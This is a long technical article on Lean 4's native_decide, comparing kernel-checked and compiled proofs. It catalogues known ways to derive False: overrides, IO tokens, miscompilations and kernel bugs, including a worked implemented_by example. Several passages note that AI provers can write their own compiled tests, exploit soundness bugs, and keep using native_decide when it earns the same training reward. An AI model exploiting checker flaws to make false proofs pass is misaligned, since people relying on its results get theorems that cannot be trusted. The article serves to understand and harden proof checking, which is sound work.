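Users do not have to trust the SAT solver. Szeider calls a component trusted if a fault in it can lead to a false theorem, and adversarial if a fault can only make the proof fail. CaDiCaL and its certificate are adversarial, while the kernel, the compiler and the compiled program's runtime are trusted. To test this division, Szeider built a tool on the same checker in Lean 4.30 and deliberately damaged its input in ten ways, such as changing one digit in a clause or swapping two parts of a certificate. The check returned false every time, and Lean produced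 no theorem. However, one debugging option in bv_decide, debug.skipKernelTC, skips the certificate check, so a proof made with it relies on the solver.

Böving, Bhat and colleagues used bv_decide to verify over 7,000 statements extracted from LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, in *Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting* (2025). bv_decide also solved more problems from a standard collection than CoqQFBV, the best earlier verified bit-blaster. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) builds on bv_decide to verify arithmetic used in zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique.

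### Why the kernel can't do this work

In the thread that Carneiro opened, Henrik Böving, who works on bv_decide, explained why the kernel couldn't take over the compiled part. Besides checking the certificate, the kernel would have to verify that the clauses express the original goal, which the compiled code does by repeating the bit-blasting. The bit-blaster is fast because it keeps the circuit in a hash map, a table in which lookups take almost no time however large it gets. At the circuit sizes he had seen, the table can hold hundreds of thousands of entries. Compiled code can update it in place, but the kernel would have to build it out of symbolic expressions and reduce every lookup.

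Carneiro answered that a table with one entry is no problem, and suspected that the kernel could check small certificates. Sébastien Gouëzel, a mathematician, asked whether most practical goals weren't small anyway. Böving replied that he had barely seen any small ones. He said that preprocessing, which uses no axioms, already solves the really easy goals, and guessed that a kernel-only mode would help perhaps 0.1 percent of users.

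The size of the certificates is also a problem. In the thread that GasStationManager opened, Böving mentioned certificates of hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. He said that recording a trace of the compiled run for the kernel to check wouldn't help, since the trace would also be gigabytes long and just as hard for the kernel to check. An earlier Lean tactic, described in Reservoir's *leanbv*, did replay certificates in the kernel, but its developers suspected that the method wouldn't scale.

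In Szeider's measurements, Mathlib's command for replaying certificates in the kernel ran out of memory on a 63-megabyte certificate, on a machine with 811 gigabytes of RAM. The compiled checker verified the same certificate in 16 seconds using 1.5 gigabytes, and verified a 58.7-gigabyte certificate in 54 minutes.

One alternative is to check the certificate outside Lean with a program like cake_lpr, which its developers verified down to the machine code. This protects against compiler bugs better than Lean can. But cake_lpr returns only a verdict, so Lean still needs an axiom that states what the verdict means for the theorem. As Szeider points out, the link between verdict and theorem then depends on the code that generates the axiom. By contrast, a native axiom states only that a particular Boolean is true, and a kernel-checked proof derives the theorem from it.

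Szeider's largest theorem is that 312 is the smallest n for which every red-blue coloring of the numbers from 1 to n contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. The proof used 25.9 terabytes of certificates and depends on 914,425 native axioms. Szeider argues that these axioms don't each require a separate act of trust, because every run relied on the same compiler and runtime.

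That seems right about the compiler, but the axioms also have to be consistent with one another. An earlier computation used 174 terabytes of certificates to prove that any 30 points in general position include the corners of an empty convex hexagon. Its runs read different certificates, but every axiom used the same constant to stand for the certificate being read, and no single value could make all the axioms true. Szeider therefore doesn't claim that theorem, although no certificate failed, and has since given each run its own constant.

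### Kernels have bugs too

Supporters of compiled proof can also point out that the kernel relies on unverified code. In the thread that Voss opened, Carneiro confirmed that the kernel does arithmetic on natural numbers with GMP, a C library for large integers. If someone redefined the natural numbers under another name, he said, calculations with them would be extremely slow because the kernel would have to count in unary. The two soundness bugs he mentioned came from adding more shortcuts of this kind. So a user who refuses native_decide already trusts some compiled C code, and the disagreement is over how much more to trust.

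In July 2026 a more serious failure strengthened this argument. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The conjecture states that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of False.

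The bug concerned nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel handles them by building an auxiliary type. If a type had a parameter that none of its fields mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the argument the user had supplied for it. Lean's elaborator would have caught the mistake, so an attacker had to use a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. nanoda did check that argument but had an unrelated bug, which its author had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The faulty step in Kumar's proof was hidden in an expression that the old nanoda accepted and Lean's kernel never checked.

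The exploit needed neither compiled code nor an extra axiom, so the kernel-only rule would not have stopped it. Lean (2026) warned in the notes for version 4.32.2, which fixed the bug, that an attacker could exploit it even against comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Six days earlier, version 4.32.1 had fixed another kernel soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for version 4.33.0, in August, list both fixes and three more soundness fixes. Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are so good at exploiting such bugs. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post about the Collatz case on Lawrence Paulson's blog.

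Critics of native_decide reply that kernel bugs get fixed. Lean's developers pushed a fix for issue 14576 an hour after it was reported. Overrides, however, are a feature, and Carneiro called the compiler "unsound by design". If a user attaches code that contradicts a definition and then proves False, there is no bug to report, because the compiler did what the user asked. Critics can also draw on de Moura's postmortem. Kumar needed two separate bugs to get past two kernels, so checking a proof twice still made cheating harder. A second kernel can't recheck a compiled run, so one error in the compiled code is enough to cheat.

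I find the reply convincing about overrides that users add, but less so about the code that comes with Lean.

A September 2026 case falls between the two. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a core function that extracts part of a string, present in every stable version up to Lean 4.33.1. When the function is called to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, its definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The security company used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof's axiom list included a native axiom.

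The file didn't need its own override, because the faulty code was already in Lean's core library. That counts against Böving's earlier argument that people can review the core overrides and then trust them. Carneiro had already said the core overrides were "definitely not" consistent as a set, though his example was input and output, which a certificate checker doesn't need. But Lean's developers treated the string bug like a kernel bug. They merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

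### Who writes the program

In GasStationManager's thread, Böving described the main use of native_decide as writing a decision procedure and running it at native speed. He considered the tactic perfectly fine as long as no third party can inject code into the part whose execution one trusts. Kevin Buzzard, who refuses such proofs in his own work, took a similar view in the thread. He said it's easy to cheat with native_decide, but someone who doesn't cheat gets fast calculations that are accurate in the way Python's are, without formal verification.

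bv_decide meets the condition in normal use. Its developers wrote the bit-blaster and the checker, and an outsider supplies only a formula and a certificate, which the program treats as data. To get a false theorem through, the outsider would need an input that makes this particular program go wrong. The Fermat file doesn't meet the condition, even though it added no override, because its authors chose the program and could aim it directly at the faulty string function. A proof file from a neural prover doesn't meet it by default either, since the model can write the test that Lean compiles.

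Mirek Olšák went further in the same thread and argued that native_decide should eventually become trusted. He wrote that the kernel can't compete with fast evaluation in the long run. He thought people could in principle remove the main reasons for distrust by proving the compiler correct and having Lean keep the kind of record of overrides that Carneiro wanted. He also mentioned that compiled runs can imply the existence of natural numbers larger than any a program could count to. He called this odd but not contradictory, and suggested that worried users think of such a number as 10¹⁰⁰.

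Weiyi Wang asked how developers would remember to look for new conflicts between the compiler and the logic, since fixing one known conflict wouldn't prevent others. There was also the expense of a verified compiler, which Niels Voss had guessed might take tens of millions of dollars of labor. Böving said that Lean's developers didn't want one at present because they would have to repair the proofs every time they changed the compiler. He thought it was more realistic to add separate engines for native computation that people could trust, and Olšák had no objection.

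## The case for provisional use: accept the run, then replace it with a kernel-checked proof

Some Lean users accept a compiled run as good evidence that a statement is true, but consider the proof unfinished until someone replaces the run with a proof that the kernel checks. Moreira-Rosa worked this way on the proofs about physical units, using native_decide while the automated proof was half written. Lean showed a warning at each use. The replacement was ready about five hours after the thread began.

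A later swap costs other people little, because theorems that build on the result use only its statement and keep working.

### Rute's four routes

On May 12, 2025, in the thread that Voss opened, Jason Rute suggested four routes that might be cheaper than verifying Lean's compiler:

1. Make a version of native_decide without known exploits, so that a false proof would require a real compiler bug.
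2. Use compiled runs as "first approximations of truth" and replace them later with proofs by more trustworthy tactics.
3. Write a stronger relative of norm_num, Mathlib's tactic for numerical calculation, that covers the common uses of native_decide and grows over time.
4. Speed up the kernel, and prove each change correct in lean4lean, Carneiro's checker.

Rute called native_decide "more of a crutch than a desired tool" and didn't know whether any of the routes was feasible. Niels Voss objected that the last three would reduce the need for native_decide without making it more trustworthy. His objection hardly matters to a mathematician, who cares about the theorem, but it matters to someone who wants guarantees about a program that people will run, because a kernel-checked proof about the program still leaves the compiler unverified.

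The first route met the same objections as Meiburg's restricted tactic. The fourth looks more promising, because Carneiro said in the thread that the kernel's algorithm was "not really optimized at all". Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"*, one of a public set of benchmarks for Lean checkers, supports this on a small scale. The official kernel takes 50 milliseconds on the test, and two other checkers take 2. However, in the thread that Mitra opened, Chris Bailey described a long attempt to fit a fast evaluation machine into the kernel. Applying Lean's reduction rules repeatedly requires finding the types of expressions and comparing terms, so the machine had to translate its state back into ordinary terms too often to gain any speed.

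### An agent that looks for replacements

In December 2025, GasStationManager built a tool for the second route, ReplaceNativeDecide. By its definition, a use of native_decide is verified if the same goal has another Lean proof that doesn't use native_decide. This definition doesn't depend on the compiler or the overrides being correct. Barring a kernel bug, a false goal has no such proof, so a use of native_decide on a false goal can't be verified. A failed search for a replacement is harder to interpret, because the search can also fail when the goal is true.

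The tool is a subagent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to which the main model can hand a specific job. It tries to replace a single native_decide in a file with an explicit proof, and the user calls it again for the next one. The prompt lists methods for the model to try. If they all fail, the model is supposed to work out what the compiled program would do at each step, then prove those steps in Lean. The kernel checks the resulting proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, provided the model hasn't altered the theorem's statement.

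GasStationManager tested the agent on Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and on a few of Kimina Prover's published solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. All the attempts eventually succeeded. The post doesn't give the number of native_decide uses or the cost of replacing them, so the test shows only that an AI agent can make these replacements in competition proofs. GasStationManager didn't want to abolish native_decide and thought it reasonable to keep both proofs, the compiled one because it is short and fast, and the kernel-checked one for security.

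In the thread that Rothgang opened, Damiano Testa had earlier wished for a more convenient option, in which native_decide would suggest a safe proof whenever it succeeded.

### One run and three replacements

An example shows what such a replacement involves. The function below, adapted from Velleman's thread *Well-founded recursion on Nat* (2026), computes the greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm. The theorem is that 6765 and 10946 have no common divisor except 1.

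```lean
def mygcd (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : b = 0 then a else mygcd b (a % b)
termination_by b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt a (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)

theorem coprime_pair : mygcd 6765 10946 = 1 := by native_decide
```

The compiled program replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a % b) until the second number is 0. It goes from (6765, 10946) to (10946, 6765), then (6765, 4181), and so on down to (2, 1) and (1, 0), computing 20 remainders in all.

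The obvious replacement is `decide +kernel`, which makes the kernel compute the same remainders. Whether it works depends on the version of Lean. The function uses well-founded recursion, and Lean's *Well Founded Recursion* explains that in older versions the kernel had to unfold both the function and the proof that b shrinks. Robin Arnez wrote that `rfl` used to fail on these same two numbers for the version of the function in Velleman's thread.

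Lean 4.27 changed the translation for functions whose shrinking quantity is a natural number. The version that the kernel evaluates now has an extra argument called fuel, which starts at about the size of b and drops by one at each call. Since b also drops by at least one, the fuel can't run out too early. The kernel takes a unit of fuel only when it reaches a recursive call, so a huge starting amount adds almost no computation. Arnez tried the 5000th and 5001st Fibonacci numbers, which have more than a thousand digits, and the kernel took 5,000 steps and about a second. At that rate, the 20 steps for the theorem above take a few milliseconds, and a user wouldn't notice that the compiled program is faster.

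This works only because of the kernel's built-in arithmetic. In unary, nobody could even write down a thousand-digit amount of fuel.

Lean 4.29 added another replacement, `decide_cbv`, which rewrites the expression one call at a time using the function's defining equation. Lean proves this equation automatically. For `mygcd`, it is `mygcd a b = mygcd b (a % b)` when `b` is not 0. The calculation doesn't use the proof that `b` shrinks, so `decide_cbv` also works for functions that the change in 4.27 doesn't cover.

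The third replacement avoids Euclid's algorithm and uses a certificate instead:

4181 × 10946 − 6765 × 6765 = 45,765,226 − 45,765,225 = 1

Any number that divides both 10946 and 6765 divides the left side, so it divides 1. Someone first has to prove, just once, that mygcd computes the greatest common divisor. The kernel then needs only two multiplications and a subtraction for this pair. The same kind of certificate would eliminate nearly all of the kernel's 5,000 steps in Arnez's test. An untrusted program can find the two multipliers by running Euclid's algorithm and recording how each remainder arises.

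### Tactics that calculate and prove at the same time

In Shubakur Mitra's thread, Adrian Marti asked for a native_decide that also outputs a proof for the kernel. Henrik Böving replied that this describes a normal tactic such as simp, Lean's general simplifier. When norm_num evaluates a sum or a product, for example, it records a lemma justifying the result, and the kernel checks the chain of lemmas. But norm_num handles only operations for which someone has written an extension, whereas Mitra wanted a tactic for every decidable proposition.

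Simp can do similar work with simprocs, small programs that compute a subexpression and return the answer with a proof. In Pechersky (2025), *structural recursion instead of well founded*, David Renshaw gave the example of a function that lists a number's decimal digits using well-founded recursion. Lean's rfl failed on it even for 12, but since Lean 4.6, simp has been able to prove that the digits of 1234567, from last to first, are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Renshaw suspected that simprocs made the difference. Mathlib had meanwhile rewritten its own digit function to use structural recursion, which lets the kernel evaluate it.

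The tactic closest to what Mitra wanted is cbv. Różowski (2026) announced it on February 16 in *Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly*, and it arrived in Lean 4.29 the following month. The name stands for call-by-value, the order in which compiled Lean programs run, with a function's arguments evaluated before the function itself. cbv proves an equation at each step and joins the equations into one proof, which depends only on the three standard axioms. cbv simplifies a goal and may leave part of it open, while decide_cbv either proves a decidable proposition or fails. Lean (2026) no longer called cbv experimental in the May notes for version 4.30.

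In Różowski's examples, decide_cbv proves that 15 is not a power of a prime, a goal on which decide had failed, and proves the same of an 18-digit number. In another example, cbv proves that the 200th Fibonacci number is divisible by 3, using a function that computes each value by calling itself on the two before it. native_decide would be hopeless here, because a compiled program that followed the definition literally would make more than 10⁴¹ calls. cbv presumably succeeds because it recognizes repeated subexpressions and evaluates them once.

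Lean's *Cbv Evaluator* describes the tactic as best-effort and warns that it can't rewrite an argument if the type of the function's result depends on that argument. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, the tactic also stops after 100,000 steps by default. The claim about numbers with three divisors requires computing 499,500 remainders, so a user would have to raise the limit or find a better proof.

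Older methods also remain in use. *PastaLean* (2026), which presents a translator from Python to Lean, describes certificates whose checking functions use well-founded recursion. decide and rfl got stuck on these functions, so the project has simp apply their equations instead. One part of the check called an external hash function that the kernel can't evaluate, so the project kept that part in a separate program, outside the Lean proof.

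### What the kernel-checked version costs

The difference in speed becomes important for larger computations. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) provides an unusually direct comparison because the same files can use either decide or native_decide.

One of the results concerns the football pool problem. Suppose eight matches each have three possible results. The theorem states that 486 betting slips are enough to guarantee that one of them has at most one wrong prediction. For each of the 6,561 possible outcomes, the file stores a hint that says which prediction to change, if any, to get one of the 486 slips. Lean checks all the hints. The authors measured whole files on a server with 512 GiB of memory:

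| File | Time and memory with decide | Time and memory with native_decide |
|---|---|---|
| Small explicit codes | 99.5 minutes, 58.7 GiB | 24.0 seconds, 3.8 GiB |
| Small lower bounds | 103.1 seconds, 7.5 GiB | 57.1 seconds, 3.6 GiB |
| Football pool codes | 77.1 minutes, 357 GiB | 37.7 seconds, 3.8 GiB |

The kernel-checked version took about 250 times as long for the first file, less than twice as long for the second, and about 120 times as long for the third. These figures probably overstate the kernel's checking time, because plain decide also runs each test in the elaborator. The project uses decide by default and keeps native_decide for everyday development, as advocates of provisional use recommend.

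Memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. *A Lean-Certified Proof of K₈(4, 2) = 23* (2026) uses the same switch and reports that a full kernel check of its main file needs 143 GiB of memory, more than most readers' machines have.

Better mathematics can make up for much of the kernel's slowness. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) tests the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors occurs at least twice. The project forbids native_decide, but the kernel doesn't have to check every number up to 10¹⁴. A short argument about remainders modulo 4 shows that the first of three consecutive powerful numbers must be odd, so the first and third would be odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. The kernel confirms a complete list of such pairs, which leaves seven candidates below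 10¹⁴. In each case, the number in the middle is not powerful.

The provisional approach has also worked on a very large proof. Laderman showed in 1976 how to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices with 23 multiplications. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that 23 is the minimum when the arithmetic is modulo 2. Tomar's first formal proof, in Lean 4.30, ran its largest checks with native_decide. It took about 478,000 processor-hours and depends on 4,381,047 native axioms. Tomar then produced a second proof in which the kernel does every check, and it depends only on the three standard axioms.

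The second, kernel-checked proof took about 530,000 processor-hours, only slightly more than the first, even though Tomar found compiled checks to be 100 to 1,000 times faster than kernel checks. Part of the reason is that the two proofs do different computations. One search in the first proof had 740 billion nodes, too many for the kernel. Tomar replaced it with two searches that are together ten times smaller and a lemma with a short proof. So the compiled proof established the theorem first, and replacing it with a kernel-checked proof required new mathematics.

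### Runs that nobody replaces

The case for provisional use depends on someone later replacing the native_decide proof with a kernel-checked one. In the Equational Theories Project, Carneiro replaced the native_decide proof within a day after a checker rejected it, but without that failure it might still be in place.

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of a trading card game in Lean, uses native_decide directly in 145 of its 2,627 theorems. The paper reports that decide failed or timed out when tried instead, because the calculations run through a standard library loop that the kernel evaluates badly. The calculations could be rewritten in a form that the kernel handles better, but the paper judges that this would take a lot of work and make the checks much slower, so it keeps native_decide.

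*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (November 2026) has 472 generated theorems that rely on compiled runs over about 170 megabytes of data files. The checking functions have kernel-checked correctness proofs, and two other programs check the same data. A kernel-checked replacement would remove the remaining reliance on the compiler. However, its authors may see little reason to write one because they already have three separate checks.

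The largest runs can't realistically be replaced directly, because even a trace of the run would be too big for the kernel, as Böving had pointed out to GasStationManager. Only a different argument helps, as it did for Tomar, and often nobody has one. The bv_decide proofs over huge certificates will therefore probably stay provisional indefinitely, which in practice means their users accept them.

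GasStationManager conceded the point about large computations but said that, in the AI proofs they had seen, native_decide was mostly used to settle small base cases. The case for provisional use is strongest for these, because a kernel-checked replacement is easy to find and quick to check.

On December 23, 2025, Kim Morrison hoped that new automation in the coming year would cover these small computations with efficient kernel-checked proofs, so that "we can wean the AIs off native_decide". The cbv tactic arrived three months later and does much of what Morrison described. In Lean 4.29 and later, a prover that needs a small base case can usually try decide_cbv or decide +kernel first. But a prover in an older release doesn't have cbv, and training won't push a model to switch if native_decide earns the same reward. Morrison's first choice was to keep reminding the owners of these systems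 to turn native_decide off by default.

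## Where compiled code and the kernel can disagree

Mathlib's documentation gives the size of the Lean compiler as the reason for banning native_decide. When Alex Meiburg proposed his restricted version of the tactic, he wrote that, as he understood it, mathematicians objected mainly to the override annotation implemented_by, not to the compiler's size. If he is right, Lean could remove most of the danger by restricting annotations, but if the compiler itself makes mistakes, someone has to fix, verify or replace it. Lean users have collected many proofs of False that rely on compiled code, and these proofs support both explanations.

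### How a disagreement becomes a proof of False

According to The Lean Language Reference, native computation can produce invalid proofs whenever it disagrees with the kernel's evaluation of the same term. Let b be a closed Boolean term, meaning one without free variables, so that a program can run it.

1. The kernel reduces b to false, so rfl proves b = false.
2. The compiled code for b returns true, so native_decide proves b = true.
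3. Together, the two equations give false = true.
4. Lean's logic proves that false and true differ, so False follows.

If the compiled code returns false and the kernel gets true, the same argument works for the negation of b. The program doesn't have to return a Boolean. If it returns 0 and the kernel computes 6, b can test whether the result equals 0. The kernel doesn't need to evaluate b, since any proof of b = false is enough for the first step.

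An author can create a disagreement on purpose with implemented_by:

```lean
def yes : Bool := true

@[implemented_by yes]
def flag : Bool := false

theorem flag_kernel : flag = false := rfl
theorem flag_native : flag = true := by native_decide

theorem contradiction : False :=
  nomatch flag_kernel.symm.trans flag_native

#print axioms contradiction
```

The first line defines `yes` as true. The next two define `flag` as false, with an annotation that makes the compiler use `yes` wherever a program uses `flag`. The kernel ignores the annotation, unfolds `flag` to false and accepts `flag_kernel`. For `flag_native`, `native_decide` compiles a test of whether `flag` equals true. The compiled test uses `yes` instead, so it returns true and Lean accepts the theorem. The last proof combines the two equations into false = true, and `nomatch` closes the goal because that equation has no possible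 cases.

The command at the end shows that Lean ran compiled code. In Lean 4.28 it lists `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?* (Hanson, 2026) prints the same pair for a harmless definition with the same annotation. From 4.29 on, the command lists an axiom with `_native` in its name. The kernel-only rule excludes the theorem in either version, but neither list includes `yes`, so the printout looks like that of a legitimate computation.

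Lean's documentation for `implemented_by` warns that an incorrect replacement makes `False` provable with `native_decide`, because Lean doesn't check that the replacement is equivalent to the definition. The annotation is mainly for speed. In one of the documentation's examples, a function tests whether two arrays are equal. Its replacement first checks whether they are the same object in memory and compares their entries only if they aren't.

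As long as nobody uses native evaluation, a wrong replacement can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel keeps using the original definition, but it can still break programs. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, gave the example of a constant that is 0 by definition but 6 when compiled. Lean lets a program read an array without a run-time check if its author has proved that the position is in range. If the position is this constant and the array has three entries, the proof is easy because the constant is 0 by definition, but the compiled program reads position 6, beyond the end of the array. Lean's developers would therefore have a reason to correct wrong replacements even if native_decide didn't exist.

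### Overrides through extern and csimp

The extern annotation replaces a definition with code in another language, usually C. The replacement can contradict the definition. It can also return different outputs for the same input, which a function in Lean's logic never does. Another annotation, export, gives a Lean function a name that C code can use. To get the effect of implemented_by, someone can write the wrong function in Lean, export it under a C name, and attach that name to another definition with extern.

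Pairing extern with export takes deliberate effort, but an honest author can also write an extern function that doesn't match its definition. A bug fix can't remove this possibility, because the annotations exist to let the compiler run different code. Many uses are harmless. Dorais (2025) asked in *Can this extern definition be used to prove False?* about a function that returns its first argument after forcing the program to evaluate the second. Robin Arnez answered with an ordinary definition that he was pretty sure had the same effect, so he saw no soundness problem.

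With csimp, an author must prove two functions equal before the compiler will replace one with the other. The documentation recommends it as a safer alternative to implemented_by. Lean's core library uses it too, and according to The Lean Language Reference, a 2026 release added csimp replacements for tests of whether a property holds for every number below some bound. Testing two million numbers previously took quadratic time or overflowed the stack.

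The weakness of csimp is that the required proof may rest on an axiom. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, declared False as an axiom and used it to prove that two constants, one equal to 1 and the other to 2, were equal. He then marked this theorem with csimp, and native_decide proved that the first constant was 2. #print axioms listed only Lean.ofReduceBool, not the false axiom.

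Kim Morrison suggested that csimp could refuse theorems with nonstandard axioms. Wieser preferred a warning, because programmers sometimes put sorry in such a theorem, planning to prove it later. This habit can also cause accidents, since an unproved equation may be wrong. Morrison wanted to exempt sorry from the warning, but Wieser objected that a project could then appear to have no missing proofs while csimp hid one. The discussion led to issue 7463. Two months later, Rute (2025) asked in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* which ways to prove False worked at the time, and Bhavik Mehta still named this issue as one.

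### Programs that read the outside world

Rute was especially interested in methods that needed no new axiom and no new `implemented_by`. Arnez found one that used input and output. Lean's logic models an input-output action as a function that takes a token representing the state of the world and returns a result with a new token. At the time, the token's type had only one value, which anyone could write down. A user could therefore run the action inside an ordinary function, and Lean's logic would treat the result as fixed.

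Carneiro had exploited this in 2023 with a program that read a random byte and tested whether it was at least 128. The kernel ran the program twice. In a quarter of attempts, it got false the first time and true the second, which gave a proof of False. #print axioms listed no axioms, because the proof called reduceBool directly and Lean tracked only ofReduceBool. Morrison corrected the list in Lean 4.2.0-rc2 by adding the axiom Lean.trustCompiler, which made the exploit visible but didn't prevent it. The first draft of this axiom stated False, and Morrison changed it to True after Carneiro objected.

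Arnez's program from May 2025, which didn't depend on chance, read a counter that Lean uses to limit how long a computation may run. It read the counter once for an input x and once for x + 1 − 1. These inputs are equal, so the logic requires equal results, but the counter had changed between the two readings. Rute found this example the most interesting because it fits into a single proof that uses only the usual tactics. A filter that looks for suspicious annotations would find none in it.

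Nobody is likely to write such a program by accident, because the author has to supply the token by hand. Fixing the problem took several attempts. In July 2025, Rute tested a new build and thought the exploit no longer worked. Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at inlining (copying a function's body to the place that calls it). Rute then added an unused argument to the function, and the exploit worked again.

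Cameron Zwarich, who was working on the compiler, was preparing a more thorough change in pull request 9631. He said it would also make sorryAx appear in the axiom list of Carneiro's random-byte proof. In September, Henrik Böving (hargoniX, 2025) redefined input-output actions as functions that take a value of an opaque type, which the logic cannot unfold. In December, Hanson assumed in *possible semantics for partial functions* (Olšák, 2025) that the random-byte example no longer worked. Carneiro replied that this didn't matter, since an extern function can have the same effect.

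In the thread that Niels Voss opened, Carneiro had also argued that an opaque token wouldn't be enough, because a program could save an old token and reuse it. In the logic, this would restore the earlier state of the world, but the compiled program ignores the token and continues from the current state. Carneiro concluded that an action must not be a function. Böving's version still defines it as one, so the objection may still apply, although Voss wasn't sure that the mismatch could lead to a proof of False.

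Even a program that leaves the token alone can depend on the machine. Hanson posted a one-line proof by native_decide that the operating system is not Windows, which works on every system except Windows. Two honest users with different computers could prove opposite statements, and a project that combined their theorems would contain a contradiction.

### Mistakes that nobody intended

Users have also found disagreements in code that Lean's developers believed to be correct. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, subtracted 1 from 0 in 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap around and the correct result is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. The tactic decide +kernel proved this result, but in Lean 4.25.0-rc2 the compiled program returned 1, and native_decide proved that instead. The program had no override of its own. Böving said a function as simple as 0 − x was enough to show the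 bug.

Unit tests for Irving's interval arithmetic package had caught this bug, as they had an earlier one in 64-bit arithmetic. Böving had a fix within five hours, and Irving confirmed that it worked in Lean 4.26.0-rc1. Böving also suggested fuzzing the compiler's code generator, which means running it on many random programs to find errors.

Overrides in the core library can also be wrong. *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, December 2025) describes an error in the override for a function that combines the entries of an array, for example by adding them up. The function takes a stop position. If that position was past the end of the array, the function's definition stopped at the end, but the override returned the starting value without reading any entries. Summing the array 1, 2, 3, starting from 0 and with a stop position of 5, therefore gave 6 in the kernel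 and 0 in the compiled program.

Böving posted a fix within an hour. It kept the compiled program's answer and changed the function's meaning in the logic to match. The next morning, GasStationManager reported that Claude Code had found inputs that crashed the fixed version.

cmlsharp wanted a theorem stating that the two versions agree on every array whose length fits in a machine word. Every array in memory satisfies this condition, but Lean can't prove it. A csimp rule needs an equation without conditions, so the theorem would not have been enough to replace the unchecked override with a checked one.

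In September 2026, Trail of Bits used a similar fault in a string function to derive Fermat's Last Theorem. The function's definition and its compiled code disagreed about a position far beyond the end of the string. In both cases the code gave the right answer for ordinary positions, so a test with typical inputs would have missed the error.

New features can make new disagreements possible. Lean's floating-point numbers used to be opaque, so users could prove little about them that a compiled run might contradict. The notes for version 4.33 in The Lean Language Reference announce a logical model of these numbers, which the developers checked against the processor's results on a set of test cases. Users can now prove theorems about floating-point calculations, but a compiled run could contradict one of them if the model and the processor differ on an untested case.

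### Equal types with different data

The compiler can also conflict with additional axioms that are consistent with Lean's logic. In one interpretation of Lean's types, the cardinality model, any two types with the same number of elements are equal, so the natural numbers and the integers are the same type. Lean therefore can't refute this equality, and someone could add it as an axiom without creating a contradiction in the logic. The conflict arises from cast, a function that turns an element of one type into an element of an equal type, because cast leaves the stored data unchanged in a compiled program.

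Hernández (2025), in *Cardinality model incompatible with Lean compiler*, built a type from the natural numbers by treating 0 and 1 as the same element. The new type has as many elements as the natural numbers, so the axiom that types of the same size are equal makes the two types equal. In the logic, casting 0 and 1 from the new type back to natural numbers must give equal results, because they are the same element. But the compiled program still stores them as 0 and 1, so native_decide proves that the results differ.

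Violeta Hernández considered this "pretty inconsequential" because there were easier ways to prove False with native_decide, such as a wrong implemented_by. In September 2025, Aaron Liu got the same contradiction without the axiom by using Mathlib's definition Shrink, which makes a copy of a type at a lower level of Lean's hierarchy of types. Because the definition depends only on which types have the same number of elements as the original, Liu could prove, using only the three standard axioms, that the copies of Hernández's type and of the natural numbers are equal. A recently added override relied on each copy storing its elements the same way as the original, so a cast between the two copies led to False.

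William Sørensen had introduced the problem in a change meant to let programs compute with Shrink. Mathlib reverted the change two days after Liu's message. No theorem in Mathlib was at risk, because the library bans native_decide, but anyone who imported Mathlib and used the tactic could have run the faulty code. Weiyi Wang had thought native_decide was fairly reliable when all the code came from Lean's core library and Mathlib, and took the example as evidence against that.

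Arnez noticed that this was the only implemented_by in Mathlib on a definition that wasn't opaque. Overrides on opaque definitions are safer because the logic has no value for the compiled code to contradict, but they still have to always return the same output for the same input.

Carneiro found a related problem in core Lean on December 15, 2025. A running program doesn't need types or statements, so the compiler replaces them all with the same placeholder. The core function withPtrEq lets a program skip a comparison when two values have the same address in memory. If a user passes it the statements True and False, the compiled code treats them as equal because both are now the same placeholder, and a short proof of False follows. Issue 1502 had already described the flaw, and Arnez had revived it a day earlier. An ordinary program has little reason to compare True with False by address,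 but someone looking for a proof of False can use withPtrEq without adding an override.

These cases mostly support Meiburg's explanation over Mathlib's. Replacement code caused the array, string and Shrink errors, and Rute thought that a wrong `implemented_by` was the most likely problem in practice. But Irving's two bugs came from compiling 64-bit arithmetic, so the compiler's size is also a concern. Carneiro said in 2023 that inconsistencies in compiled code were "considerably more frequent" than soundness bugs in the kernel. That comparison predates the kernel bugs of summer 2026.

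### A number too large to reach

Mirek Olšák found a case in which running compiled code gives strange results but apparently not a contradiction. Lean lets programmers mark a function as partial so they don't have to prove that it finishes. The logic treats such a function as an unknown constant, while compiled code runs it as written.

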